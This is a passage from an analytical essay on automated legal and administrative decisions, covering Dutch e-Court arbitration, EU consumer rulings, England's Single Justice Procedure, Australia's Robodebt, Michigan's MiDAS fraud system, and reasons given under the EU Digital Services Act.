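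The critics were largely right about e-Court's secrecy. It had not published its awards or a list of its arbitrators, though it began to publish some of this after the reports came out. Arbitration is usually confidential, but Bauw (2018), in *Geschillen als handelswaar*, argued that this custom suits businesses that choose their own arbitrators and can protect their own interests. Consumers who are brought into arbitration by standard terms depend on outsiders being able to check the process.

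Bauw's more serious charge was that e-Court depended on the companies that brought the claims. Only creditors could start a case, so e-Court might lose a customer if an arbitrator rejected too many claims. e-Court denied having any contracts with these companies or receiving referral payments, but its prices are hard to reconcile with that. Enforcing an award required a court's permission, which cost 124 euros, yet e-Court charged only 85. It told Netjes and Lodder that the explanation was classified. They called this "a bit odd" and concluded that the companies must be covering the difference. That conclusion supports Bauw's suspicion more than their own view that e-Court appeared sufficiently independent.

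Two members of parliament asked Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, about the reports, and his replies appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van Nispen en Jasper van Dijk* (2018). They quoted one debtor's father, who had not understood from the letter that the family could still get out of the procedure, and mentioned an arbitrator who reportedly signed awards without looking at them. Dekker answered that fully automated decisions with no judge involved were concerning, because a judgment can have drastic consequences and each person's situation needs its own assessment.

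The members asked about reports that debtors already owed 133 euros for the bailiff's summons two weeks into the month's waiting period, and that cases began after three. Dekker agreed that this would breach the clause. e-Court replied that its software made it impossible to start a case early, but even if true, that didn't address the charge. A deadline in the software doesn't protect a debtor's choice if someone outside the system can charge her for using the time. Dekker also concluded that bailiffs had no legal basis for charging debtors for these summonses at all.

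In April 2018 the judges responsible for such cases decided to put questions to the Dutch Supreme Court when e-Court next requested enforcement. Accounts differ on who then stopped the system. Netjes and Lodder write that the courts would no longer approve awards until the Supreme Court had ruled. Bauw writes that e-Court withdrew all its pending requests once it learned of the plan, so the judges had no case in which to ask their questions. Either way, e-Court stopped operating, and it had not resumed when Netjes and Lodder published their article in 2019.

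Netjes and Lodder at first largely agreed with e-Court's critics, but after a legal analysis they concluded that it met the fair-trial standard in Article 6 of the European Convention. Customers could still choose a court after the dispute arose, which an ordinary arbitration clause doesn't allow. They had, in effect, a month and five days to respond, while an ordinary court might give them a week's notice of a hearing. A human decided every contested case. Netjes and Lodder thought most of the remaining objections were political or came from judges protecting their own business.

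The comparison with ordinary courts is the strongest part of their case. Dutch district courts also checked default claims only lightly, and Netjes and Lodder describe the process as little more than rubber-stamping by the court's registry. Judges also had a financial interest in these cases. The lawyer Matthijs Kaaks estimated that undisputed debt cases earned the judiciary around 200 million euros a year, with each case costing about 12 euros to process and bringing in at least 119 euros in fees. Objections to e-Court's defaults therefore probably apply to many of the court defaults they replaced.

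But some of their evidence has the same weakness as the default figures. They cite GGN's figure that only five people in 33,000 procedures complained of not understanding the process, but people who don't understand a procedure are among the least likely to complain about it. They also report, citing an article co-written by e-Court's founder, that nobody had ever proved e-Court's calculations wrong. Even a correct calculation doesn't prove that the customer owed the money.

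Netjes and Lodder also conceded that silence is too weak a basis for giving up the right to a court, and that e-Court should ask for explicit consent if it ever reopened. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Because 88% of defendants did not reply at all, requiring their consent would have sent most cases back to the ordinary courts.

### Checks that do not depend on an objection

A system can also treat silence as settling some questions but not others. The Court of Justice of the European Union took this approach in case C-618/10 in 2012. A Spanish bank had lent Joaquín Calderón Camino 30,000 euros for a car, with interest of 29% on late payments, and applied for an order for payment when he fell behind. Under Spanish procedure, the judge could not examine the interest term unless the borrower objected.

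The court held that EU consumer law does not permit such a restriction. A judge who has the necessary legal and factual information must be able to check for unfair terms even if the consumer has said nothing. The court recognised that consumers may stay silent because the deadline is too short, a defence would cost too much compared with the debt, or they don't know their rights. A court can still hold a debtor's silence against him when deciding whether he missed the payments, but not when deciding whether the contract is fair.

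The reference to necessary information is a weak point, since a judge can't check a contract that the form never asked for. In 2019, in cases brought by the Estonian lender Bondora, the court held that judges handling European orders for payment, the EU's cross-border version of the procedure, may ask the creditor for the contract terms to check them. This restores some protection, but it also brings back the reading that automation was supposed to spare judges.

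The Dutch dispute was partly about who had done this reading. Dekker told the Tweede Kamer that courts must apply consumer law unasked even when the debtor does not appear. Bauw saw no sign that e-Court's arbitrators were doing so. Netjes and Lodder replied that an arbitrator reviewed each company's terms once, before the computer processed its claims. That could work well, since thousands of customers sign identical insurance contracts, and one careful review may protect them better than a judge's quick look at the same clause in every case. But e-Court did not publish its reviews, so outsiders could not tell whether they were careful.

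Even a judge who makes this kind of check properly can miss some errors. The judge can find an unlawful interest rate by reading the contract, but can't tell from it whether the debtor has already paid. The court can learn that only from the debtor or the creditor's records, so to catch such errors it has to improve its notices or audit the creditors.

### When silence can lead to a conviction

Some public bodies have treated silence as a sign of wrongdoing, as Michigan's unemployment agency did when people did not answer its questions about suspected fraud. English criminal law is more careful, but a defendant who does not respond can still be convicted. Under the Single Justice Procedure, introduced in 2015, one magistrate with a legal adviser can decide minor cases, such as watching television without a licence, from written documents and without a public hearing. The defendant receives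 a notice and has 21 days to enter a plea or ask for a hearing.

Failing to reply does not count as a guilty plea, so the magistrate must still decide whether the written evidence proves the offence. It usually does when nobody has disputed it. A defendant who learns of the conviction later can formally declare that she didn't know about the case, which cancels the conviction and lets the case start again. Compared with a payment order, this procedure adds a human reader and requires evidence, but these safeguards did not prevent a large error in the prosecution of rail passengers.

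Train companies had used the Single Justice Procedure to prosecute people for fare evasion under an 1889 railway statute. In August 2024 the Chief Magistrate, Paul Goldspring, declared six test convictions void because the companies had no power to use the procedure for that offence. Estimates at the time put the number of affected prosecutions at around 74,000. Magistrates and their advisers had been deciding these cases for years.

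The mistake was visible in every file, because the file named both the prosecutor and the offence. Software does this kind of check well, and a simple table of which prosecutors could bring which charges would have blocked these cases when the companies filed them. The magistrates, who read only one side's papers and read them quickly, missed the mistake partly because so few defendants had a lawyer who might have raised it.

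By then, Parliament had also enacted a procedure that needs no magistrate. Under the automatic online conviction provisions of the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, a person accused of an offence on a list set by ministers can plead guilty online, agree to be convicted automatically and accept a fixed penalty. Because the defendant must actively take these steps, nobody can be convicted under these provisions by failing to reply.

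This reverses the division of work at e-Court, where the computer decided the case when the debtor didn't answer and a human took over when she did. The criminal version is a more sensible protection against bad notice, since an online plea shows that the accusation reached somebody who responded. It gives less protection to people who don't know they have a defence. Passengers who pleaded guilty in the rail cases had also answered their notices, but their pleas didn't reveal that the companies were using the wrong procedure.

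## When a legal test is replaced by a formula

The rail prosecutions failed over which companies may bring which charges, a question that a simple table could have answered. Many legal questions are harder to compute, and an agency with a savings target may replace one with an easier question that it can answer from its database. Government agencies in Australia and Michigan did this in the 2010s when they used software to decide that people who had claimed benefits owed them money. In both places, a great many of the decisions had no proper basis.

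Neither Robodebt, the Australian scheme, nor MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) needed advanced technology. Robodebt averaged people's income. MiDAS did the same and also sorted people by their answers to a multiple-choice form. A clerk with a calculator could have reached the same results more slowly, so the errors did not come from a model too complex to understand. Still, people often describe these systems as artificial intelligence gone wrong. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, cites a Bloomberg Law headline that attributes the errors in Michigan to "faulty AI", and the AI Incident Database carries a report on the Michigan system.

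### A year's pay and 26 fortnights

Since July 2010, Australian law has applied its income tests for benefits to each fortnight separately, as Justice Murphy explains in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the service that pays benefits. Someone with irregular work could be entitled to a full payment one fortnight and much less the next.

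The tax office had much coarser records, which showed the total an employer had paid someone over a longer period. From July 2015 to November 2019, Robodebt spread that total evenly across the fortnights it covered. In the simplest case, it divided a year's pay by 26. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits, and treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

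Suppose a woman works for 13 fortnights of the year at 1,000 dollars a fortnight and spends the other 13 unemployed and on benefits. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above 100 in a fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefits, so she was entitled to the full payment and owes nothing. But the formula spreads her 13,000 dollars of earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives 500 dollars a fortnight, 400 above the threshold. The result is a calculated overpayment of 200 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, and a debt of 2,600 dollars.

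The result depends on when people earn their money and when they claim. Everyone in this table earned 13,000 dollars over the year.

| Earnings | Time on benefits | Income reported while on benefits | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 13 fortnights, nothing in the others | The 13 fortnights without work | Nothing, correctly | 0 | 2,600 |
| 500 in every fortnight | 13 fortnights | Nothing, falsely | 2,600 | 2,600 |
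| 500 in every fortnight | 13 fortnights | 500 each time, correctly | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 in 13 fortnights, nothing in the others | All 26 fortnights | All earnings, correctly | 0 | None (an apparent underpayment of 650) |

The first two people have identical government records, with the same annual pay, the same 13 fortnights on benefits and no reported income. Yet one owes nothing and the other owes 2,600 dollars. No formula could tell them apart using these records, because the records don't show what each person earned in a particular fortnight. The mismatch between their pay and the income they reported is a good reason to ask for payslips, but it can't establish whether there is a debt.

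Averaging doesn't inflate everyone's debt, as the last two rows show. It did so much damage because people tend to claim benefits in the weeks when they aren't earning, which is when a yearly average overstates their income. The people most at risk of a false debt had used the system as intended, claiming when they lost work and stopping when they found it.

The court's 2021 declaration was narrow. It made a debt decision invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned the same amount each fortnight. The government could still use an average if it had some evidence that the person's wage was steady.

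### Who had to prove the debt

When the average was higher than a person's reported income, the system automatically sent them a letter that pointed out the difference and told them to confirm or update their income by a deadline. Otherwise, the department would use the tax office's figures, which might result in a debt. If the person sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the system treated their earlier reports as wrong and the tax office's total as income earned in equal fortnightly amounts.

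Normally, someone who claims money has to prove that the other person owes it. Robodebt shifted this burden to benefit recipients, although formally the department was only asking them for information. The department already had evidence on the legal question, because recipients had reported their income every fortnight at the time. It used an average instead of those reports, then asked recipients for better evidence.

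The woman in the example would have had to prove that she earned nothing in 13 fortnights, possibly several years earlier. She might have needed old bank statements and a letter from a former employer. Justice Murphy said that people often had substantial difficulty getting such records. A one-sentence objection stops an Estonian payment order, but it would have done little for a Robodebt recipient, who had to provide enough information to explain the discrepancy.

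Some people did find their records, and many of them owed money. For about 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the later class action, the department calculated debts largely from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied. In these cases, the mismatch led to an inquiry that produced evidence of what the person had actually earned each fortnight.

The government unlawfully asserted debts based on averaging against about 433,000 people, totalling at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars, or about 4,070 dollars each. It recovered about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. It could also take the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

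These totals count debts without a lawful basis, though some of those debts were at least partly owed. When the department later recalculated some of them from better evidence, it found that the person owed at least as much as it had collected. The original debt could be correct by chance, but the recipient had no way of knowing whether it was.

### The Royal Commission and the settlements

The government conceded a test case in November 2019, accepting that a debt based on averaging was invalid. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA, says that in 2020 the government decided to reduce all such debts to zero and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. In June 2021, Justice Murphy approved a class action settlement of 112 million dollars on top of the refunds. He called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence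 that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and wrote that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then obtained evidence that the court had not seen. The government gave it more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the preface by Commissioner Catherine Holmes. She called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". In July 2023 the Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the new prime minister, Albanese, quotes the Commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

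The Commission also traced who had known what, and Justice Beach quotes its findings at length in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the legislation, which was based on actual fortnightly income. Policy staff warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, officials at the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, told ministers in a document that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it and agreed that the officials should develop the plan further.

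By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned the legal problem. It said that no legislation was needed, left out averaging, and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income. Cabinet approved it. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew about the earlier advice and never asked why it had been reversed. It also found that the unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before the government ended the scheme.

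This evidence led two members of the class action to apply to appeal against the 2021 settlement, and in 2025 the two sides agreed on a new one. It added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known about, or been recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of an act and the harm it would cause. On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach approved payments of up to 548.5 million dollars, including 475 million in compensation. People who repaid money on an averaged debt can generally take a fixed 1,750 dollars without further proof, unless they always owed at least what they paid. Those with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

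About 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The cost figure matches the sum of the two settlements and the 1.763 billion dollars in cancelled debts. If SBS News calculated it that way, about a billion dollars of it is money the government never collected and had no right to.

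Individual payments may take until July 2028. The government also had to make sure the compensation wouldn't reduce anyone's benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported plans to exempt the payments from tax and income testing, and Parliament passed the bill in September 2026.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency spent 44.4 million US dollars on MiDAS, which it launched in October 2013. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that the agency wanted to replace a 30-year-old computer system, prevent improper payments and do without more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. Soon after the launch, the number of people suspected of fraud grew fivefold.

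The fullest description of the process is in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, published on FindLaw. Four women who had received fraud findings were suing, and two of the agency's supervisors had appealed. Most of the detail comes from Judge Batchelder's dissent, which drew on the trial court's many opinions. Judges at that stage have to read disputed facts in the claimants' favour, so a jury might have seen some of those facts differently.

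An investigation usually began in one of two ways. Sometimes a former employer objected to a claim, and the agency accepted the objection without question. In other cases, MiDAS divided a claimant's quarterly income evenly across the quarter's 13 weeks and compared the result with the benefits paid. In Batchelder's example, a woman receives benefits in January and earns 1,300 dollars at a new job in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned 100 dollars every week, including the weeks in January when she had no job. Robodebt made the same mistake, but averaged income over a longer period.

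MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire, which didn't contain the word "fraud" and presented the matter as one of eligibility. One question asked whether she had intentionally given false information. Answering "No" had no effect. The result depended on her answer to the next question, which asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight choices. Four of them, such as not understanding how to report earnings, led to a finding that she had received too much by mistake. Three others led to a finding of fraud: that she needed the money, that someone else had reported for her, or that someone else had filed her claim. Only "Other" took her case out of the automatic process.

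None of the specific answers on the form let a claimant say that she had met the conditions for benefits. The form had space for an explanation, but MiDAS used it only if she had ticked "Other". A victim of identity theft who truthfully ticked that someone else had filed the claim would have received a fraud finding for that answer.

A wrong click in British Columbia's Solution Explorer can make someone lose a good claim. In Michigan, a wrong click or a failure to respond could lead to a finding of fraud. MiDAS, the state's automated system, found fraud if the agency didn't receive an answer within ten days of the mailing date. According to a US Department of Labor investigation, most of the system's automatic fraud findings resulted from missing answers.

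People had many innocent reasons for not answering. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so some of its letters concerned benefits that had ended years earlier. It used old addresses from its database, and nobody checked whether people still lived there. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the system sometimes never sent the questionnaire, or sent it to an online account that the person no longer used. Thousands of letters came back as undeliverable, and nobody at the agency followed them up.

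Recipients got the decision in three separate letters, none of which mentioned the others. One gave the fraud finding, another a related ground for disqualification, and the third the amount due. Recipients had 30 days to protest. They could call a number for more information, but the state's Auditor General found that the agency had left more than 90% of the calls unanswered. According to FOX 17's account of a 2016 audit, the agency also needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before finding fraud.

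Claimants had to repay the benefits in question, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest of 1% a month. In Batchelder's example, a woman who had received 400 dollars four years earlier would owe 3,232 dollars: the original 400, a penalty of 1,600, and 1,232 in interest. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead claimant, learned that she owed 34,475 dollars from her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. Another claimant learned of her debt only after the state had taken her tax refunds and part of her wages.

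### When did the state take the money?

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, but eight years later it was still in dispute whether the agency had violated the constitutional right to due process, which generally requires notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property. In 2019, the appeals court had held that ending benefits and seizing money without notice or a hearing would clearly violate that right. By 2023, evidence had shown that the four remaining claimants lost nothing on the day the agency found fraud, because their benefits had already ended and the state collected from them months or years later.

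The majority, led by Chief Judge Sutton, therefore treated the notices and the 30 days to protest as protections that came before any loss. It gave the two supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. Batchelder thought the loss came when MiDAS issued its finding, which was already a decision that the person was guilty and had to pay. On that view, the questionnaire was the only warning anyone got, and it didn't mention fraud.

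The majority's reading fits the wording of the notices, which gave people 30 days before the decision became final, much better than it fits the women's experience. None of them had received the notices or understood their significance, so the several levels of appeal that impressed the majority were of no use to them. The majority did consider the delivery failures, but found no evidence linking the two supervisors to them. It also agreed that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy".

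A separate class action in the state courts, *Bauserman*, did produce compensation. In January 2024, the Michigan Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr, or a little under $7,000 each on average. Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency was still taking some people's wages. It also continued to treat a fraud finding as final if the person had not protested within 30 days, even if they had never received the finding, Kohl writes. Kohl also notes that the legislature reduced the penalty from 400% to 100%.

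### How often MiDAS was wrong

Several error rates for MiDAS are in circulation. They seem to conflict mainly because they describe different sets of cases.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share found wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's first review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% | 20,900 |
| Later review: decided by software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Later review: some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
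| Later review: both groups together | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The best-known error rate, 93%, is also the least representative. Michigan Public's *State review* reported at the time that it came from a review of only some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged, and Batchelder notes that others have since questioned it. The later figures, which Charette reports, cover far more cases. If all the cases in the first review were among the 40,195 that software decided alone, the error rate in the rest was about 75%, which is still terrible but suggests that the first batch was worse than average.

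Writers often apply the 93% to the wrong total. Kohl, for example, applies it to more than 60,000 fraud findings, which would mean over 55,000 were false, but then says 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The 40,000 figure is much closer to what the later review implies.

Of the other two error rates, the one for cases involving a person is lower by almost half, but the review can't show that the person caused the difference, because nobody assigned cases to staff at random. People who ticked "Other" left the automatic process, while people who never replied stayed in it, and these groups probably differed in other ways. The 44% error rate is also far too high to be reassuring. An employee who starts from the same averaged income and the same presumption of guilt may well reach the same wrong answer.

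All of these figures measure false findings of fraud. Some of the people accused may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, in which case they would have owed repayment but not the penalty.

### Errors that brought in money

Both agencies chose a proxy they could easily calculate from data they already had, and both stood to gain from errors in their favour. The Australian government expected its package of welfare measures to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, mostly through the income matching that became Robodebt. Payments on false debts would have counted towards that target as much as payments on real ones.

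In Michigan, penalties and interest went into a fund that grew from about 3 million dollars to more than 69 million in little over a year, according to Charette. Batchelder gives an increase of 152 million "during its brief use of MiDAS", but the increase probably took longer, since Michigan Public reports the same growth, from about 3 million to 155 million, between 2011 and 2016. The legislature used 10 million dollars from the fund to help balance the state budget.

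The size of the penalty made accuracy even less important to the agency's income. Repayment and penalty together came to five times the original benefit, so if five people had received equal amounts, collecting in full from one of them would bring in as much as the agency had paid all five. The agency could lose many appeals and still collect more than it had paid out.

A rise in revenue or fraud findings doesn't show whether a system is catching more cheats or accusing more innocent people. When suspected fraud grew fivefold, the agency could have found out why by having staff investigate a few hundred findings from scratch before collecting any money. Instead, the state published its first review more than a year after it had switched off the automatic decisions.

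Robodebt would have been even easier to test. The department could have taken 500 past recipients whose payslips it already held, calculated their debts by averaging, and compared the results with debts calculated from their actual fortnightly pay. Once the scheme was running, the department also kept receiving evidence without having to look for it, as recipients sent in their records and tribunal members rejected averaged debts. Neither agency seems to have had a target for how many of its decisions should be right.

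The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed part of this problem by recommending that the departments document the assumptions and data behind the savings they expect from such programmes, and give them to the finance department to test. This would help most if the assumptions included an error rate. A finance department that tests only whether the savings are realistic could approve a scheme that reliably collects money from people who don't owe it.

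### Bad specification and official choices

The government's own lawyers had raised the problem with averaging months before Robodebt began, and officials then wrote a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. From 2017 at the latest, the people who decided to continue the scheme had good reason to think it unlawful. The failure was therefore more than a mistake in translating "income in each fortnight" into code, which a clear statement of the law would have fixed. The programmers may have followed their instructions perfectly.

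Other parts of Robodebt look more like design faults. The Commission recommended that the agency write down which groups a compliance programme should exclude, and put the mechanism for excluding them into the technical specifications. It also recommended removing any feature that lets a vulnerability marker on someone's file expire automatically. A well-meaning official could approve a system without thinking of either safeguard.

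The faults in MiDAS are harder to classify. Questionnaires that never went out were probably a software failure. A staff team wrote the eight answers when it drafted the forms, and may simply have been careless. But the manager who led the MiDAS project testified that the agency presumed an overpayment, and likely fraud, before it sent the questionnaire. An agency that presumed this had little reason to let people answer that they had been entitled to the money.

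Stephen Geskey, who advised the agency's director, repeatedly recommended against using the decision tree to find fraud. According to the dissent on FindLaw, the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, refused to abolish it. When the Department of Labor challenged the automatic findings, Geskey drafted the letter defending them. Some administrative judges who heard appeals also raised concerns, because the agency was giving them its reasons without the claimant present. The agency took those judges off the fraud cases.

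The majority in *Cahoo* said it would have decided the case the same way if staff had carried out every step by hand: "Technology has nothing to do with it". That may be right about the supervisors' immunity, but automation let the agency apply a bad policy in tens of thousands of decisions before anyone outside the agency could stop it. Staff could hardly have searched six years of claims by hand, and a caseworker who phoned the woman in Batchelder's example could have quickly learned that her job began in March. The 44% error rate where staff took part suggests the policy would have done harm without the software too, but to fewer people.

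The private companies that worked on MiDAS argued that they had only followed the state's orders. According to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Judge David Lawson rejected that defence because people who carry out an order may be liable if they had reason to question it. Kohl reports that one vendor said afterwards that the system had worked as the state intended. In Australia, the 2026 settlement ended the misfeasance claim before trial, so the court never had to decide which officials had known that Robodebt was unlawful.

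## Giving reasons

Giving reasons for a decision serves three purposes. First, reasons show the losing side what to challenge. A claimant contesting a fraud finding by Michigan's unemployment agency, which announced each finding in three separate letters, needed to know what the agency thought she had done and which rule it thought she had broken. Second, reasons let a reviewer, such as an appeal court, check the decision without rehearing the whole case. Third, they restrain the decision-maker, because some results turn out to be hard to justify in writing.

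Reasons can restrain a decision-maker only if they are given before or with the decision. American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, as Brandes (2026) explains in *Record Sufficiency*. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later, but it can't add new ones. The EU's Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a fault whether or not the decision was lawful in substance.

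### One refusal, written three ways

A buyer's washing machine breaks down, and she asks for her money back through the shop's online claims system. The shop's rule 8 promises a refund to buyers who report a fault within 60 days of delivery. She ordered the machine on 3 March, received it on 20 March and reported the fault on 10 May. That is 51 days after delivery, so she should win. But the software counts from the order date, gets 68 days and refuses the claim. The shop could word the refusal in any of these ways:

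- "Claim refused. Code R14."
- "We have carefully reviewed your claim. Unfortunately, it does not meet the time limits in our terms."
- "Rule 8 allows a refund if the buyer reports the fault within 60 days of delivery. You ordered the machine on 3 March and reported the fault on 10 May, 68 days later, so we have refused your claim."

The table shows whether a reader could find this error, and three others that might lie behind the same refusal.

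| Error | Bare code | Template | Reasons tied to facts and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software counted from the order date instead of delivery | No | No | Yes, because the rule and the date don't match |
| The shop recorded the wrong date for her report | No | No | Yes, because she knows when she reported it |
| Consumer law gives her longer than 60 days | No | Perhaps, since she knows a time limit was the problem | Yes, if the reader knows the law |
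| The software really refused her because she had made three earlier claims | No | No | No |

The template is worded more politely than the code but is hardly more useful. With the full reasons, the buyer can find the counting error without legal training, and a reviewer can redo the sum in a minute.

Brandes tested the same distinction on invented records. In one, a system had flagged a change to a medical trial as important under a rule that covered only changes made after enrolment began, but the record listed enrolment as starting after the change. The record passed every automatic format check, although a reader who applied the rule to the listed dates could see that the result was wrong. In another record, Brandes rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement. That record also passed every check, and no reader could have detected the false vote without a separate log to compare it with.

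Full reasons might also have prevented the washing machine error, if a person had written them. An employee who types "within 60 days of delivery" and then an order date has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch. Software can fill in the same sentence thousands of times unnoticed, so its designers have to program a separate check for the mismatch.

### Which tribunal decisions come with public reasons

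Members of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal write full reasons for their final decisions, and anyone can read most of them online. But most disputes end in other ways. The table uses the tribunal's figures for the year to March 2025.

| How the dispute ended | Number | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision, except intimate images | 1,496 | Written reasons |
| Final decision about intimate images | 102 | Usually nothing, to protect the people involved |
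| Default or non-compliance decision | 1,097 | A form listing amounts, or written reasons |
| Agreement or withdrawal | 3,740 | Usually nothing |
| Tribunal refused to accept or resolve the claim | 493 | No general promise to publish |

About 22% of disputes therefore ended in a type of decision for which the tribunal routinely publishes full reasons. The largest group of disputes left no public reasons because nobody decided who was right. That is usually what the parties wanted, but a business that always settles with customers who complain can keep a recurring fault out of the public record.

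The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Searching CRT Decisions* states that the tribunal publishes all default and final decisions, as its governing law requires, although its annual report doesn't count default decisions among the final decisions it publishes. Default decisions contain very little. The form used in one *CRT Default Decision and Order* has a column for what the applicant asked for and another for what the tribunal ordered, and it ends with a total of 810 dollars.

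A reviewer can check the sums on such a form, but not whether the respondent owed the money, because the tribunal generally assumes liability when nobody replies. But the form makes this clear, so a respondent who reads it can work out that her best argument is that she never received the notice, the usual ground on which the tribunal cancels default decisions.

People who break the tribunal's rules after joining a case can get a fuller explanation of the decision. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Pioneer Garage Limited (dba Pioneer Chrysler Jeep) v. General* (2024), a car dealer brought a claim and then ignored mandatory directions. The tribunal's vice chair, Andrea Ritchie, decided the case without the dealer's participation but still wrote and published reasons.

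### Billions of statements of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that make far more decisions than any tribunal to give reasons for them. Under Article 17, a service that removes a user's post or suspends an account must send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement must cover the restriction, the facts, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under that ground, and how to seek redress. Online platforms must also submit a copy, without personal data, to a public database, using a form with 35 fields.

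The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists about 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms in 180 days. At that rate, platforms file as many statements in seven seconds as the Civil Resolution Tribunal makes final decisions in a year. According to the same page, 43% of the platforms' decisions were fully automated.

That 43% depends on how platforms describe their own decisions, and some of the descriptions are hard to believe. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025 with the summary reports that the same platforms must publish. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions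 as manual, although it had made them almost instantly. Excluding advertisements, YouTube's summary listed almost 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, while the database contained about 170,000 such actions.

The European Commission says its new reporting templates make it easy to compare how platforms moderate content. Trujillo and colleagues studied the first reports to use those templates, and the answers were inconsistent despite the common format.

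Many entries also contain too little to explain the decision. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.58 billion statements from 2024. All eight platforms filled in the required fields, but TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never used the optional ones that could have added detail. On average, platforms gave the vague reason that the content was outside the "scope" of their service in 42.68% of statements in an early period and 41.04% in a later one. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already identified such generic categories as a key problem.

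In one exception, a specific label helped Tessa and colleagues explain a sudden rise in LinkedIn's moderation on 11 September 2024. They could link it to the European elections because LinkedIn had labelled the removed comments as election misinformation. They couldn't do the same for a wave of account suspensions on TikTok because TikTok's reasons were too general.

Brandes looked at the wording of 25 statements, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, even though the form has a field for that. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another explained that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the form would upload. In the best statement, the platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions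 that the extension didn't use, which its developer could check and fix. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, with Brandes checking it. Still, the "VIDE" entry shows that software that tests only whether a field is filled can accept an entry with no information in it.

The platforms may not deserve all the blame. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out that the law requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark. They also found that the database's 17 categories overlap, which is visible in the published form. A platform that removes a nude image, for example, can often accurately choose either a specific category or "other violation" of its terms. When the researchers had a language model sort 447 policy documents into the categories, it chose this catch-all most often. This is weak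 evidence of overlap, because a human annotator agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all labels in a test sample.

The database is more useful for statistics than for checking individual decisions. It leaves out the posts to protect privacy, so an outside reader can't judge whether a particular post broke the rule. It also has no field for how to challenge a decision. The statement sent to the user must include this and may be more detailed in other ways, so audits of the public copies don't show how well users can contest decisions. But a platform that can complete the form by choosing "other violation" has little reason to reconsider a doubtful removal.

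### Explanation on request

A company can also wait until somebody asks for an explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case in the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman in Vienna whom the court calls CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked for an explanation, and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

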